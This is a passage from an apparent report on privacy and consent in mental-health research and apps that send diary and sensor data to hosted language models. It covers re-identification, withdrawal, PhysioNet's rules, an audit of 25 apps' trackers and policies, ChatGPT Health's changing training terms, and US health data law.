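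Evidence from other kinds of text is mixed. According to Lermen and colleagues, Nyffenegger and colleagues found that even the best models struggled to name people in anonymised court decisions, though they often succeeded with Wikipedia text. Lermen and colleagues also cite Xin and colleagues, who found that commercial redaction of medical records and chatbot conversations left enough meaning for an attacker with some background knowledge to infer sensitive traits. Diaries are probably closer to those records and conversations than to court decisions, which are formal documents rather than personal accounts.

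*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) gives a reason to doubt that any tool will reliably remove private information from diaries. Whether a phrase is private depends on its context, so no rule can list in advance what to remove. For example, "funeral" is harmless in most entries but identifying in a few, and a tool strict enough to catch every such case might delete nearly everything.

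A team can still test how well its own redaction prevents re-identification. Lermen and colleagues suggest that, before releasing a dataset, researchers could study whether AI agents can identify the people in it. Testing this on real participants would mean sending their diaries to another hosted model, this one with web search. A safer test would be to ask a dozen colleagues to keep the diary for two weeks, then redact their entries in the same way and see how many of them an agent can identify when spending a few dollars on each person.

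## Consent forms that leave out the model provider

Participants can weigh the risk of re-identification only if a study tells them where their words will go, but papers rarely report what participants were told. Wang and colleagues write that PULSE's participants consented to phone sensing and surveys, but do not report what they were told about outside companies. In *Development and Preliminary Evaluation of an AI Chatbot-Based Psychosocial Self-Management Program*, Lee, Park and Nam (2026) gave a fuller account and admitted a gap in it.

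### A chatbot for women with infertility

Lee and colleagues built a chatbot on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to help women at one South Korean fertility clinic manage stress and put their feelings into words. Twenty women enrolled in the summer of 2025. Two withdrew consent after the first questionnaires, and the other 18 reported finishing all six sessions over two weeks. Their stress scores fell while those of a comparison group rose slightly, though the team recruited the two groups at different times. The study collected no phone-sensing data, but the women typed about their emotions much as they might in a long diary entry.

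At enrolment, the team told the women that the program ran on Claude, Anthropic's generative AI model, and asked them not to type their name, contact details or clinic. The consent form covered the study's purpose, data use, confidentiality and participants' rights. Each woman opened the chatbot through a link and signed in to her own Claude account, so Anthropic's ordinary terms governed the conversation. But neither the protocol approved by the ethics board nor the information sheet included a separate statement on how Anthropic would process the text, how long it would keep it, or whether it might train models on it. Lee and colleagues list this as a limitation and recommend that future studies state these points explicitly.

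Every woman had agreed to Anthropic's terms when she opened her account, but someone who accepted them to get help with a work email had not considered whether she wanted the same company to hold details of her fertility treatment. The terms also changed during the study. Anthropic introduced its choice about training in August 2025, so a woman who enrolled in July could not have read about it in any consent form.

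The accounts also made the study less private than it may have seemed. Each conversation belonged to a signed-in account, which normally has an email address attached, so a woman's messages could still be linked to her even if she left out her name. Lee and colleagues describe the chatbot as an anonymous space, and it may well have felt like one because there was no person on the other end.

The design had advantages. The research team never collected or stored conversations, so a break-in at the university would have exposed only questionnaires and session records. Each woman could also delete her own chats, which PULSE's participants could not do with their prompts, but she was unlikely to delete a copy that nobody had told her about. The team also could not check what the chatbot had told women in distress and had to rely on them to report problems.

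### What consent has to include

Valid consent to research requires that the researcher disclose what will happen and that the participant understand it, agree freely, and be able to withdraw later. Sending data to a hosted model makes each of these requirements harder to meet.

Disclosure is difficult when the facts change after people have signed. PULSE's participants enrolled before Anthropic released the model that read their diaries, so no form could have named it. Lee and colleagues had chosen their provider before they recruited anyone, so they could have described its terms at the time, though not the change that came in August. Anibal, Gunkel and colleagues (2026) write in *LLM research on public biosignals data is needed to protect patients* that researchers' conversations about consent often cover future use in general terms but rarely mention what could happen if someone enters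 a patient's record into ChatGPT or a similar service. (Biosignals are recordings of the body, such as heart rhythm, voice or movement.)

Consent is free only if the person loses little by refusing. In the fertility study, a woman willing to answer the researchers' questionnaires but not to share her words with Anthropic would have had to give up the whole program. A separate tick box for the hosted model would solve this if people who left it blank could still take part, perhaps using only the questionnaires or a small model on the researchers' own machines, such as the MiniLM classifier in the PULSE tests. The separate box matters more when participants are paid, because without it a student who refuses the transfer also loses the money. It would not help Maya, whom Dana mentions in her diary, because no form Dana signs can give Maya a choice.

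### Copies that remain after someone withdraws

Suppose Dana's study sends one prompt a day through an ordinary API account from 2 November, and she withdraws on 20 November. The table shows what happens to her data from the day she withdraws. The row on comparison cases applies only to systems like PULSE, which put one participant's records into prompts about another.

| Where the copy is | Who can remove it | What happens after 20 November |
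|---|---|---|
| The study's server | The research team | The team can delete it that day, though backups may take longer |
| The provider's logs | The provider, on its own schedule | The last prompt normally goes by 20 December; Anthropic may keep flagged text for two years |
| Prompts about other participants | The provider, on its own schedule | Each new prompt that includes her entries starts another 30 days, until the team takes her out of the comparison pool |
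| A chat in her own consumer account | Dana | It stays until she deletes it, and then for up to 30 days |
| A dataset the team has shared | Every researcher who downloaded it | It stays, unless each of them acts |
| A model the team trained on her entries | The research team, by training it again | Her influence on the model stays until then |

The research team can handle only the first and last rows itself, and the last requires retraining a model. The team can stop sending Dana's data immediately, but the provider will delete her earlier prompts on its own schedule.

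Withdrawing a patient's data is laborious even in a research network that has planned for it. *Implementing informed consent in federated medical research* (2026) describes how a German hospital network removes one patient's data in six manual steps, beginning with a phone call to the trusted office that manages patients' codes. That office passes the code to the central database, which erases the patient's data and confirms the erasure. The office then asks each hospital to erase its own copy, and finally deletes its index entry for the patient. This works because every organisation involved has agreed to act on such requests. A study that adds a model provider needs either a similar agreement with the provider or a short storage period, and most small teams will find the short storage period easier to get.

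Some researchers openly state the limits on withdrawing data. *The Dialogue study* (2025), the protocol for a Danish trial of virtual-reality therapy for eating disorders, promises to delete the data of people who withdraw if they ask. But it says that participants cannot withdraw de-identified data once the team has shared it with third parties. A prompt that identifies a participant only as P-117 arguably counts as such data as soon as the software sends it to the model provider. Participants might not like this limit, but stating it is more honest than promising only that they can withdraw at any time.

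Deleting records doesn't remove their effect on a model already trained on them. Methods for removing that effect are called machine unlearning. According to *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI* (2026), whether a withdrawal must also cover what a model has learned is a separate question from deleting the records, and the answer depends on the circumstances. *Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation* (2026), which discusses photographs of faces, notes that full retraining is expensive and that nobody has validated the alternatives for governing medical AI. It recommends that consent forms at least guarantee to leave a person's data out of future training and state that the effects of past training will remain. For a study that uses a business API, this mostly concerns models the team trains itself, since OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer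 opts in. For people who use their own consumer accounts, it also concerns the provider's models.

### What people think they are agreeing to

Phone sensing is hard to explain even without a hosted model. Martinez-Martin, Greely and Cho (2021), in *Ethical Development of Digital Phenotyping Tools for Mental Health Applications*, point out that people need to understand what others can infer from seemingly mundane data such as screen taps, and that these findings are only probabilities. Dana may expect her bedtime to be sent to a computer, but she is less likely to expect the computer to return the word "worsened", or to know that such a result is often wrong.

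Many people also overestimate how much the law protects them. Deeney, Sonig and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 adolescents aged 12 to 17 and 20 of their caregivers about tools that read mood and behaviour from sensor data, for *Perceived Sensitivity of Sensor-Based Digital Health Data*. Most thought the data highly sensitive and were reluctant to share it beyond their clinical team. Yet many trusted existing protections, and they often misunderstood or overestimated how HIPAA would protect this kind of data. The mistake matters because even medical records largely lose HIPAA's protection once a patient uploads them to a consumer AI platform, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence*.

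Sonig, Deeney and colleagues (2024), in *What patients and caregivers want to know when consenting*, list what an equal number of adolescents and caregivers, very probably the same 40 people, wanted to know before agreeing. The numbers who raised each topic were:

| Topic | Adolescents (of 20) | Caregivers (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| What good the technology would do | 13 | 19 |
| How it reaches a conclusion, and how to contest one | 18 | 12 |
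| Whether it is accurate | 12 | 16 |
| Security, privacy and misuse | 12 | 15 |
| Consent and control | 7 | 15 |

A consent form for a hosted model should answer several of their questions, including where the data would be stored, who could see it, how long collection would last and whether anyone would use the data for another purpose. One caregiver asked whether a device would pick up everybody talking around her son. One adolescent wanted to see the results before they went to the doctor. That request would be awkward for a system like PULSE, which made 16 judgements about each moment and showed participants none of them at the time.

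The 2023 interviews were about sensing tools in a clinic, not prompts sent to an AI company. The sample was small and came through one US research project, so the counts show which questions come up but not how common they are among patients generally. But 18 of the 20 caregivers had at least a bachelor's degree. If people with this much education overestimate HIPAA's protections, the misunderstanding probably isn't due to a lack of schooling, and form writers can't assume that readers know the law.

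People also confuse agreeing to take part in a study, which is a matter of research ethics, with agreeing that an organisation may process their personal data, which is a matter of data protection law. In some countries, a university may rely on a different legal ground for processing and not need the second kind of consent. Someone who confuses the two may think that leaving the study automatically ends all use of their data. *Should consent for data processing be privileged in health research?* (Dove and Chen, 2020) calls this confusion "consent misconception" and argues that the law should encourage researchers to get consent for processing but not require it.

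The women in the fertility study signed a university consent form that described the study, and had separately accepted a company's terms of service that described a general-purpose chatbot. Lee and colleagues report that they gave the women no document that connected the two and explained what Anthropic would do with the study's conversations.

### Students who signed up before language models

Researchers cannot rewrite the consent form for data collected years ago. GLOBEM, the student dataset that both Englhardt and colleagues and Ji and colleagues put into prompts, comes from 497 undergraduates at the University of Washington. *GLOBEM Dataset* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the students signed a consent form, took part for ten weeks a year between 2018 and 2021, and received up to $245 a year. The research team deleted the data of anyone who left during the study. It released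 daily and weekly summaries instead of raw locations, shifted the dates by a random number of weeks, and withheld demographic details except by special request.

The release is still sensitive. Besides sleep, movement and calls, it contains questionnaire scores for depression, loneliness and everyday discrimination, and in some years the consequences of drinking. Xu and colleagues recruited more students from minority groups to test their methods on a more varied population. This makes the dataset more useful, but people in small groups are easier to single out.

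GLOBEM is a public dataset with restricted access. PhysioNet, a repository for medical research data run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, releases it only to researchers who have completed training, been approved as credentialed users and signed its Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement, version 1.5.0. In the agreement, each researcher promises not to try to identify anyone and states, "I will not share access to PhysioNet restricted data with anyone else."

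The agreement doesn't mention language models, but PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) states that the ban on sharing covers sending data through APIs or using it on online platforms. If sending MIMIC data through an API counts as sharing access, sending GLOBEM data does too, because GLOBEM's users sign a data use agreement of the same kind and the notice opens by referring to PhysioNet's credentialed and restricted data in general. The notice is mainly about MIMIC, a collection of hospital records, and its requirement of zero data retention names only that collection, but this is a weak argument that the detailed conditions don't bind GLOBEM users.

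PhysioNet's notice prohibits sending data through APIs, but then sets conditions for doing so. PhysioNet strongly recommends running a model locally. Researchers who use a cloud service must verify that it doesn't store the data, train on it or let anyone review it. PhysioNet warns that even a service advertising zero data retention may fall short because of its logging or caching, and that providers may change their policies without notice. It tells researchers not to use a service whose practices they can't fully verify.

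Ordinary API accounts at OpenAI and Anthropic don't meet these conditions because the companies store data for 30 days. Batch jobs and uploaded files don't meet them either, even under zero retention. Ordinary requests to a model without special storage rules would probably meet them under an approved zero-retention agreement. Anthropic could still keep flagged text, but a table of step counts and bedtimes is unlikely to trigger a misuse classifier. The researcher would still have to get written confirmation that nobody reviews the data, turn off caching where possible and check the terms again before each round of experiments, so a local model would be less work for many teams.

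PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) also said that the agreement prohibited sending data to OpenAI's API, but it suggested specific alternatives, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service if the researcher opted out of human review. The 2025 notice endorses no platform. PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026), which runs to 7 November, lists no later rule on language models.

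Englhardt and colleagues worked in 2023, when the older advice applied or no advice existed yet. Ji and colleagues published in 2026, after the stricter notice, and tested GLOBEM records on models from four companies. They may have had zero-retention terms with each company, or run some of the models on their own machines, but their paper doesn't mention the terms. Authors could state the terms in one sentence, and journals could ask for this whenever a dataset comes with such an agreement.

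Anibal and colleagues object to restrictions like PhysioNet's. They call the guidance vague because academics are expected to know a company's caching, logging and review policies but aren't told which platforms qualify. They also doubt that anyone can enforce it, because a researcher can paste data into a chatbot without disclosing it. As an example of how agreements fail, they cite de-identified records of about 500,000 UK Biobank participants that briefly appeared for sale on Alibaba's shopping sites. Finally, they argue that doctors and patients already use these models, so a ban mainly prevents independent researchers from testing how well the models work.

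These are good reasons to write clearer rules but weaker reasons to drop them, since a rule that some people break still stops others. Anibal and colleagues' recommendations don't help the 497 students, because they apply to datasets that researchers are still collecting or preparing to release. The students' protection depends on the agreement that each later user signs.

### Proposed remedies and their problems

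Anibal and colleagues mainly propose that consent explicitly cover language models. Participants would learn what others could infer from their data, how someone might use those inferences, that training is practically irreversible, and that researchers have limited control over outside AI systems. They could then allow some uses and refuse others, for instance by agreeing to a study of one biomarker but not to language model training.

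Participants in the fertility study knew they were using Claude but lacked information about storage and training, so naming the model isn't enough. A name also goes out of date quickly, and a list of every possible inference would be too long for most people to read. Anibal and colleagues think researchers often overstate the risk that franker forms will drive people away and leave small or skewed samples. MindKind, a study of how young people want their mental health data governed, provides some evidence for this. In a randomised trial, it found no difference in enrolment between several models of governance and consent, while clear explanations written for young people improved participation.

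Deeney and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which replaces the single signature with an online account where participants can change their choices as the research develops. CHRIS, an Italian biobank (a store of samples and health data for later research), has offered dynamic consent for about ten years. O’Dea, Naz and colleagues (2026) report in *Building the foundations for global data banking in digital phenotyping* that few CHRIS participants changed their choices, but that participants valued being able to.

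The objections are mostly practical. O'Dea and colleagues warn that asking for consent again with every study tires people and slows research. A 2023 review by Lee, Koo and colleagues, summarised by AJMC, found that dynamic consent supports autonomy and trust but raises problems of cost, accountability and access for people who are less comfortable online. Lay, Gasparini and colleagues (2025), in *A rapid review of the benefits and challenges of dynamic consent*, say the value of investing in such systems is unclear. Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Medical research with human samples and health data*, reject it as the solution for research on stored samples and data. Dynamic consent is also limited when the model is hosted, because if Dana switches off the model in her account, the study can stop sending her entries, but the switch does not affect the prompts the provider already holds.

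Under "broad but deep" consent, a person agrees once to a wide range of future research, after a thorough explanation of who will control the data and under what rules. Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019) defend this approach in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, arguing that the main risks in a biobank are harm from information and research that violates a participant's values, and that one good explanation can cover both. However, *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* (2024) reports the worry that people can't make a decision that fits their values without details of each use. This objection seems stronger for phone sensing than for blood samples, because participants usually give blood only a few times, while a phone keeps recording. By week five, a person may be in a very different state from when they signed.

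O'Dea and colleagues combine broad and dynamic consent for a databank of phone data from young people with depression. Participants would give broad consent at enrolment, with separate levels of permission, and researchers would send them a yearly summary. Participants could opt out if the scope of the project or the list of people with access changed. New kinds of processing, including new AI models, would require dynamic consent. Participants who withdrew could keep their data out of future training, but models already trained would not change.

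This seems the most workable of the proposals, though O'Dea and colleagues say that some of it still needs testing. Its weak point is how often it would have to ask, since providers release new models every few months and a notice for each one would bring back the fatigue that the design is meant to avoid. A study could instead ask again only when something changes that affects the participant, such as the company, the storage period, who may read the text or whether anyone trains on it. The team would still have to read the terms for each new version, because Anthropic's 30-day rule for its strongest models arrived with a new model.

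Researchers have much less to explain in a consent form when they keep the data in-house. Under *FAIR-Birth* (2026), a German protocol for testing an AI-supported birth-planning app, researchers process coded data on the university's own or trusted research computers and do not train the model on it.

### A paragraph for the form

The paragraph below suits a study like Dana's that sends ordinary requests to OpenAI, has turned off stored answers and has not opted in to training. It needs its own yes and no boxes, separate from the signature for the whole study. A team that uses another provider or a zero-retention agreement would have to change the details, and should write to participants if any of them changes later. The request not to name other people belongs on the diary screen, where participants will see it as they type.

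> To estimate your mood, we will send your diary entries and daily phone summaries to OpenAI, the US company that runs the AI model we use. The model's estimates can be wrong. We remove your name, but your words could still identify you. OpenAI normally deletes its copies within 30 days. It may keep some for longer for safety or legal reasons, and its staff may read them. It does not use your data to train its models. You can say no to this and still take part for the same payment. If you leave, we will stop sending your data and delete our copies, but we cannot take back copies that OpenAI still holds.

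## Mental health apps and ChatGPT Health

People who use a commercial app accept a privacy policy, which the company writes and can change, instead of signing a consent form that an ethics board has approved. *What's on Your Mind?* measures how well such policies match what apps do. In the summer of 2026, a team from two University of California campuses compared the policies of 25 Android apps for mental health and life coaching with the apps' code and network traffic.

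### Checking 25 apps against their own policies

The team searched Google's US app store in English for terms such as "therapy" and "counseling" and kept 25 apps with at least 10,000 downloads. Ten are AI companions or chatbots, including Replika and Wysa. The others offer self-help courses, meditation, journaling, or sessions with human coaches and therapists. Five require a code from an employer or clinic, so the team could fully use only 20.

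The team scanned each app's installation file for trackers, which are ready-made packages from other companies that report how people use an app. The scanning tool compared the packages with a list of 432 known trackers. A second tool listed the permissions each app could request, such as access to the camera or microphone.

The researchers filled in mood check-ins, wrote journal entries and chatted in the apps on a Samsung phone while recording where the phone sent data. They decrypted the traffic of eight apps. For the other 12, they could see which servers the phone contacted but not what it sent. They also typed an invented phrase, PURPLE-CANARY-1234, into 12 of the 20 apps to see where it would be sent. In the five of these apps whose traffic they could read, the phrase went to the app's own servers.

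The team had two language models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, record whether each policy disclosed camera use, audio recording, named AI providers, named trackers and advertising. Two researchers also labelled every policy by hand. The models disagreed with the final human labels in only 7 of 240 cases, none of them about AI providers, so errors in reading the policies can't explain the gaps the team found.

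### Trackers the policies leave out

All 25 apps contained at least one tracker. The scanner found 127 trackers in total, and the apps' policies named 19 of them. Thirteen policies named none. Only Limbic's policy named every tracker in its app, which had two, but it did not mention that the app could request access to the microphone. Talkie, a companion app with more than 10 million downloads, contained 21 trackers, and its policy named none of them.

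The most common trackers were Google's general-purpose analytics and crash-reporting tools. Trackers that report crashes are much less intrusive than those that serve advertising, but 14 of the 20 apps also contacted at least one service that sells advertising or works out which advert led someone to install the app.

An advertising network can learn about someone's mental health without reading their diary. Android gives each phone an advertising ID that its apps share, so a network with code in both a therapy app and a shopping app can tell that the same person uses both. The team cites Kim (2023), who found 11 data brokers willing to sell information on Americans' mental health conditions, in bulk for as little as six cents a record. The team did not trace data from any of the 25 apps to a broker.

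Aura told new users that their answers were "private and will not be shared", yet the app contained 11 trackers and its policy named one. The researchers argue that many assurances like this contradict the apps' practices. Aura's wording is hard to reconcile with its code, but the researchers recorded only which companies each app contacted, not what each tracker received, so the traffic records don't show that anyone's answers reached an advertiser.

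### Which apps name their AI provider

Of the 25 policies, 14 state that outside AI companies process user data, but only five name the companies. The other nine use phrases such as "AI services". The table shows this alongside what these 14 policies state about training AI on users' content.

| AI provider in the policy | Allows training on user content | Rules out training, fully or partly | Silent on training |
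|---|---|---|---|
| Named | Youper | Stoic | Aura, Rosebud, Yana |
| Mentioned but not named | Noah, Pi | BetterUp, Replika, Wysa | Clarity, Hapday, Headspace, Rocky |

Stoic, a journaling app, was the only one whose policy both named the companies that might receive users' words (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) and stated that nobody would train models on them. Stoic also denied selling data or sharing it with advertisers, but the policy's accompanying cookie table listed cookies for targeted advertising.

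When a privacy policy names the model provider, users can look up that provider's terms. Yana's policy names OpenAI, so its users can find OpenAI's rules on storing API prompts and training on them. Headspace's policy refers only to "AI", which could mean any company, so its users can't look up the provider's terms or know whom to ask for deletion.

Of the 11 apps that mention no outside AI company, three (Talkie, Ash and Neurofit) have an AI chatbot as their main feature. They may run their own models and so have no outside company to disclose, but outsiders can't check this.

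### What happens after the first hop

The researchers could observe only the connection from the phone to the first server it contacted. If that server belonged to the app's maker, they could not see anything it later sent to OpenAI or Anthropic, because that traffic does not pass through the phone. For most of these apps, the only evidence of a transfer to a model provider is therefore the company's own policy. The researchers could not confirm that the five apps that name a provider send it anything.

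Rosebud is a journaling app whose servers handle all its AI requests, so the researchers saw none of them. They did find that the app downloads a list of models as it runs. The list included Gemma, a Google model, although Rosebud's policy names only OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq. Google may be an undisclosed provider, but Gemma has open weights, so Rosebud could also run it on its own machines or use it through one of the companies it names.

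Rocky, a coaching app, was easier to observe because it was less carefully built. The phone sent the text of each coaching message directly to Amazon's speech service, which turned it into audio, and the app stored each recording under a file name that contained the spoken sentence. Rocky's policy mentioned neither Amazon nor speech synthesis. The app also contained a permanent key to an Amazon account, which it used to make these requests. This was a serious security mistake, and the team reported it to the developer in November.

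Sending everything through the app's own server is safer because it avoids exposing such a key and gives some protection against eavesdroppers. But it also hides the transfer from researchers, and better measurement from the phone's side won't reveal it. To learn of the transfer, someone would have to inspect the company's servers or contracts, or the law would have to require the company to disclose it. The team argues for mandatory disclosure.

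### Carelessness or intent

The researchers warn against treating their results as proof of deliberate misconduct. Developers may add another company's code without auditing it, copy standard policy wording, or not know what the law requires. The developers' replies partly support this. The team wrote to all 25 on 15 November 2026, and three had answered by 19 November. Limbic said that its microphone permission came from a customer-support package, that the app never used it, and that the next release would drop it. Noah said it did not use its camera permission.

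Developers have less excuse for not knowing what trackers collect. Google, Meta and AppsFlyer, which make some of the most widely used trackers, publish what their code collects, and their terms require developers to inform users. Hapday, the third company to reply, fixed the problem three days after the team's message. On 18 November, it updated its policy to name its analytics services and its AI providers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

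Deleting data is also harder than it should be. Only eight of the apps let people delete their data inside the app, and 15 require an email, which leaves a written record that the person used a therapy app.

### What people assume about general chatbots

Many people use a general chatbot instead of a specialised app. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 US adults who used one for their mental health at least once a month, most of them ChatGPT. The interviews, held in August and September 2024, lasted about 45 minutes. The team left the word "privacy" out of its recruitment material to avoid attracting mainly people who already worried about privacy.

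Seven of the 21 participants believed that HIPAA or similar rules protected what they told a chatbot. One woman recalled signing confidentiality papers with every therapist she had seen, and assumed that ChatGPT's terms contained the same promise. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used their conversations. Thirteen had never read a privacy policy for these tools, and five had tried.

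Kwesi and colleagues also found that some people thought their emotional disclosures weren't worth protecting, which the team calls "intangible vulnerability". One man worried about hackers getting his credit card number or learning where his children went to school, but not about what he had told the chatbot about his weight, a subject he avoided with his wife. He used Pi, whose 2026 policy allows its maker to train models on what users write.

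Ten participants took precautions, mostly by leaving out names and dates, though one asked the chatbot to treat her as a 65-year-old woman in a book. The other 11 took none. Some trusted the company and five thought precautions were pointless, but five others liked the idea that their struggles might help improve the AI for other people. If a company openly asked for permission to train on such conversations, some users would probably agree.

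The sample is small, and people who take paid online studies tend to be younger and more comfortable with technology than average, so the counts don't give national rates. But Deeney and colleagues also found the mistake about HIPAA among the adolescents and caregivers they interviewed about sensing tools, so it probably isn't limited to this group.

### What people can connect to ChatGPT

More than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT Health lets people add their medical records and sensor data to these conversations. OpenAI began testing it with a limited group in January 2026 and opened it to US adults on its free and paid plans on 23 July.

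OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT* lists what people can link to their accounts:

- Apple Health on an iPhone, including data that Oura, WHOOP, Garmin and other devices or apps pass to it;
- medical records from supported US hospitals and clinics;
- accounts with One Medical, a chain of clinics, and Function Health, which sells laboratory tests.

In November, OpenAI brought ChatGPT Health to Android phones through Google's Health Connect (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*). The feature also reached the desktop app and Dots, OpenAI's proactive assistant (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*).

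People choose which categories of Apple Health data to share, and ChatGPT can read the data but can't change anything in Apple Health or a hospital's records. They can also enter their conditions, medications and family history. Family history describes parents and siblings, who, like Maya in Dana's diary, have no say in whether their information is shared.

For people with a wearable, ChatGPT Health amounts to phone sensing with a hosted model, without a study or research team. It can look for links between sleep and routine and send an update when it detects a new trend, even if the person hasn't asked. OpenAI does not intend the feature for diagnosis or treatment.

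### From a separate space to any chat

OpenAI has changed the terms considerably since January. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, it promised "purpose-built encryption and isolation" for health conversations and ruled out training on them. People could connect their records and Apple Health only inside the separate Health space, according to an early help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*

| | January 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 |
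|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use connected data | A separate Health space | Any chat | Any chat |
| Memories from health chats | Stay within Health | Can shape other chats | Can shape other chats |
| Training on the connected data | No | No | No |
| Training on chats that use it | No | No, whatever the user's settings | Allowed unless the user turns training off |

OpenAI dropped the separate space in July because testers were not using it much. More than 70% of their health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, for instance when someone with a food allergy asked for recipes. Convenience is a reasonable argument for the change, but the figure also means that the space's isolation had covered fewer than 30% of those conversations.

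People who want separation now have to arrange it themselves. They can create a project, which is a folder of chats within ChatGPT, and restrict its memory to that project. They can also use a temporary chat, which creates no memories and is not used for training while it stays temporary, according to OpenAI's *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*. Early testers keep their old chats in a project that still has the stricter memory rule.

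In July, ChatGPT asked by default before using connected health data in an answer. Since September, new connections have followed the user's general setting for plugins, which is "Allow low-risk actions" by default. OpenAI also offers "Always ask", so the new default presumably lets ChatGPT read the data without asking each time.

### The November change to training

The most important change came on 19 November, when OpenAI updated its *Health Privacy Notice* (2026). Depending on the user's ChatGPT settings, OpenAI may now use conversations that refer to the synced data, "and content derived from it", to improve its models. It had previously promised not to train on such conversations whatever the settings were. OpenAI says it made the change to make ChatGPT a better health assistant. It still does not train its main models on the synced data itself or use that data to target advertising.

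The setting that allows training on chats is on by default in consumer accounts, according to The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a blog post based on OpenAI's documentation. Someone who connects a watch and changes nothing has therefore agreed, in OpenAI's terms, to training on their health chats.

The distinction between data and conversation protects users less than it seems to. Suppose Dana connects her watch and asks why she is so tired. ChatGPT replies that she slept 4.7 hours on Tuesday, went to bed at 02:50 and has been staying up later for two weeks. The record from her watch stays out of training, but OpenAI may train on the reply, which repeats the record's most revealing figures next to her own account of the week. OpenAI does not say in the notice whether the new rule covers conversations from before 19 November.

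If Dana had typed the same words into a diary app that uses OpenAI's API, OpenAI would not train on them unless the app's maker had opted in. OpenAI's default terms on training protect people who use ChatGPT directly less than people who use such an app. However, the app may have trackers, and its maker may train its own models on her entries.

### Deleting and disclosing health data

When someone disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the data synced from it within 30 days. If Dana disconnects her watch on 1 December, the sleep figures should be gone by 31 December. The chats that quote them stay until she deletes them, and she has to check separately for memories that ChatGPT formed from those chats. The AI Downside notes that turning off training does not affect data that OpenAI has already used.

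OpenAI states that it does not sell personal data. It may pass health information to contractors that provide hosting, customer service or safety monitoring, which may use it only for that work. It may also disclose information to meet a legal obligation, in a business deal such as a merger, to protect the safety of users or the public, or when it decides in its "sole discretion" that someone has broken its terms. Most large services reserve similar powers, but they matter more here because the account may hold a person's prescriptions and test results.

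ChatGPT could also share information through its other plugins, for example by sending a running partner a training plan based on Apple Health data. OpenAI has added checks that this sharing matches the user's request, and ChatGPT may ask for confirmation before sensitive actions. OpenAI tests these checks with simulated attacks but has not published how often they fail.

OpenAI encrypts all chats and adds further encryption for connected health data. This protects against thieves and eavesdroppers, but OpenAI's own systems have to read the data to answer questions about it. OpenAI does not offer a business associate agreement for the consumer feature and directs clinics and insurers to separate products. So the seven interviewees who thought HIPAA covered their chats would still be wrong if they used ChatGPT Health.

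### The critics and OpenAI's answers

The first objection to ChatGPT Health was about a gap in the law. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) was published the day after the January announcement. In it, Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out that companies not covered by HIPAA set their own rules for collecting, using and sharing health data. OpenAI responded at the time that it would keep health information separate from other chats and not train its models on it.

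Crawford's argument has held up better than OpenAI's answer. OpenAI ended the separation in July, and in November it narrowed its promise about training to cover only the synced data. It made both changes unilaterally, as its terms allow, and published them. Users can still turn training off, and real conversations may well help the models recognise urgent symptoms, so there is a case for the new rule. But a legal duty would protect users better than a promise that a company can withdraw within a year.

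A second complaint is that the training switch doesn't stay off. The AI Downside describes a September discussion on the Hacker News forum in which many users reported that the switch had turned itself back on after an app update or a change of plan, though several users in the European Union said theirs had stayed off. Forum posts can't establish how common the problem is, and some people may have misremembered their settings. OpenAI says that it respects opt-outs, and that either the switch or a request through its privacy portal is enough. Anyone with health data connected could reasonably file the portal request as well, since it doesn't depend on the switch.

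### What makes a choice free

*What's on Your Mind?* cites earlier research by Kollnig and colleagues, who found that fewer than 3.5% of Android apps obtained valid consent for tracking, meaning they gave people a real option to refuse. People can refuse almost any service by leaving it, so a real option has to mean more than that. A sensible test is whether someone who refuses one use of their data loses only what depends on that use.

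Connecting a watch to ChatGPT passes this test. Someone who declines won't get answers based on their sleep record, because ChatGPT doesn't have it, but they can still ask any health question. Training also passes, at least in what people lose by refusing, because ChatGPT works the same with the setting off. The undisclosed trackers in the 25 apps fail, because an app can record a mood without notifying an advertising network that someone opened it, and people can't refuse a tracker they have never heard of.

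Samsung Health reportedly gave its users a much harder choice in 2026, between letting Samsung train AI on their health data and losing the data they had synced. If that is right, it clearly fails the test, because storing step counts and sleep records does not depend on training a model with them. A new user would lose almost nothing by refusing, but someone with years of records would have a strong reason to agree to terms they might have turned down at the start.

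Because storage costs money and nobody is owed a free service, a company can fairly charge for storage, or close it after giving people time to download their records. But those reasons don't explain why it should require permission to train in exchange for storage.

Some people have little choice about using a chatbot, even when its data terms are good. About half of the participants in the study by Kwesi and colleagues said they could not afford professional help or could not get it for other reasons. One lived in a rural area with few therapists and had no friends to talk to. When people have so few alternatives, their continued use of a chatbot is poor evidence that they find its data terms acceptable.

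A person who connected their medical records in July could have left the general training setting on because OpenAI had promised that it would not affect health chats. On 19 November the same setting began to cover those chats. OpenAI says only that it may send an email or other notification when it makes a material change to the notice. Unless it told these users clearly and asked them again, they are now allowing training on their health chats without having decided to.

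## United States law: the limits of HIPAA and Washington's health data act

US law on health data depends mostly on who holds the data and much less on how sensitive they are. Dana's diary entry about the cold and the skipped dinner can fall under different rules depending on where she types it. The table covers the case where she lives in Washington State, which has one of the country's strictest health data laws, and each service sends her entry to a hosted model.

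| Where Dana types the entry | Main rules for whoever runs the service | Main rules for the model provider |
|---|---|---|
| Her clinic's app | HIPAA and Washington's medical records law | HIPAA, through a business associate agreement |
| A university study | Research ethics rules; usually neither HIPAA nor Washington's health data act | Its contract with the university |
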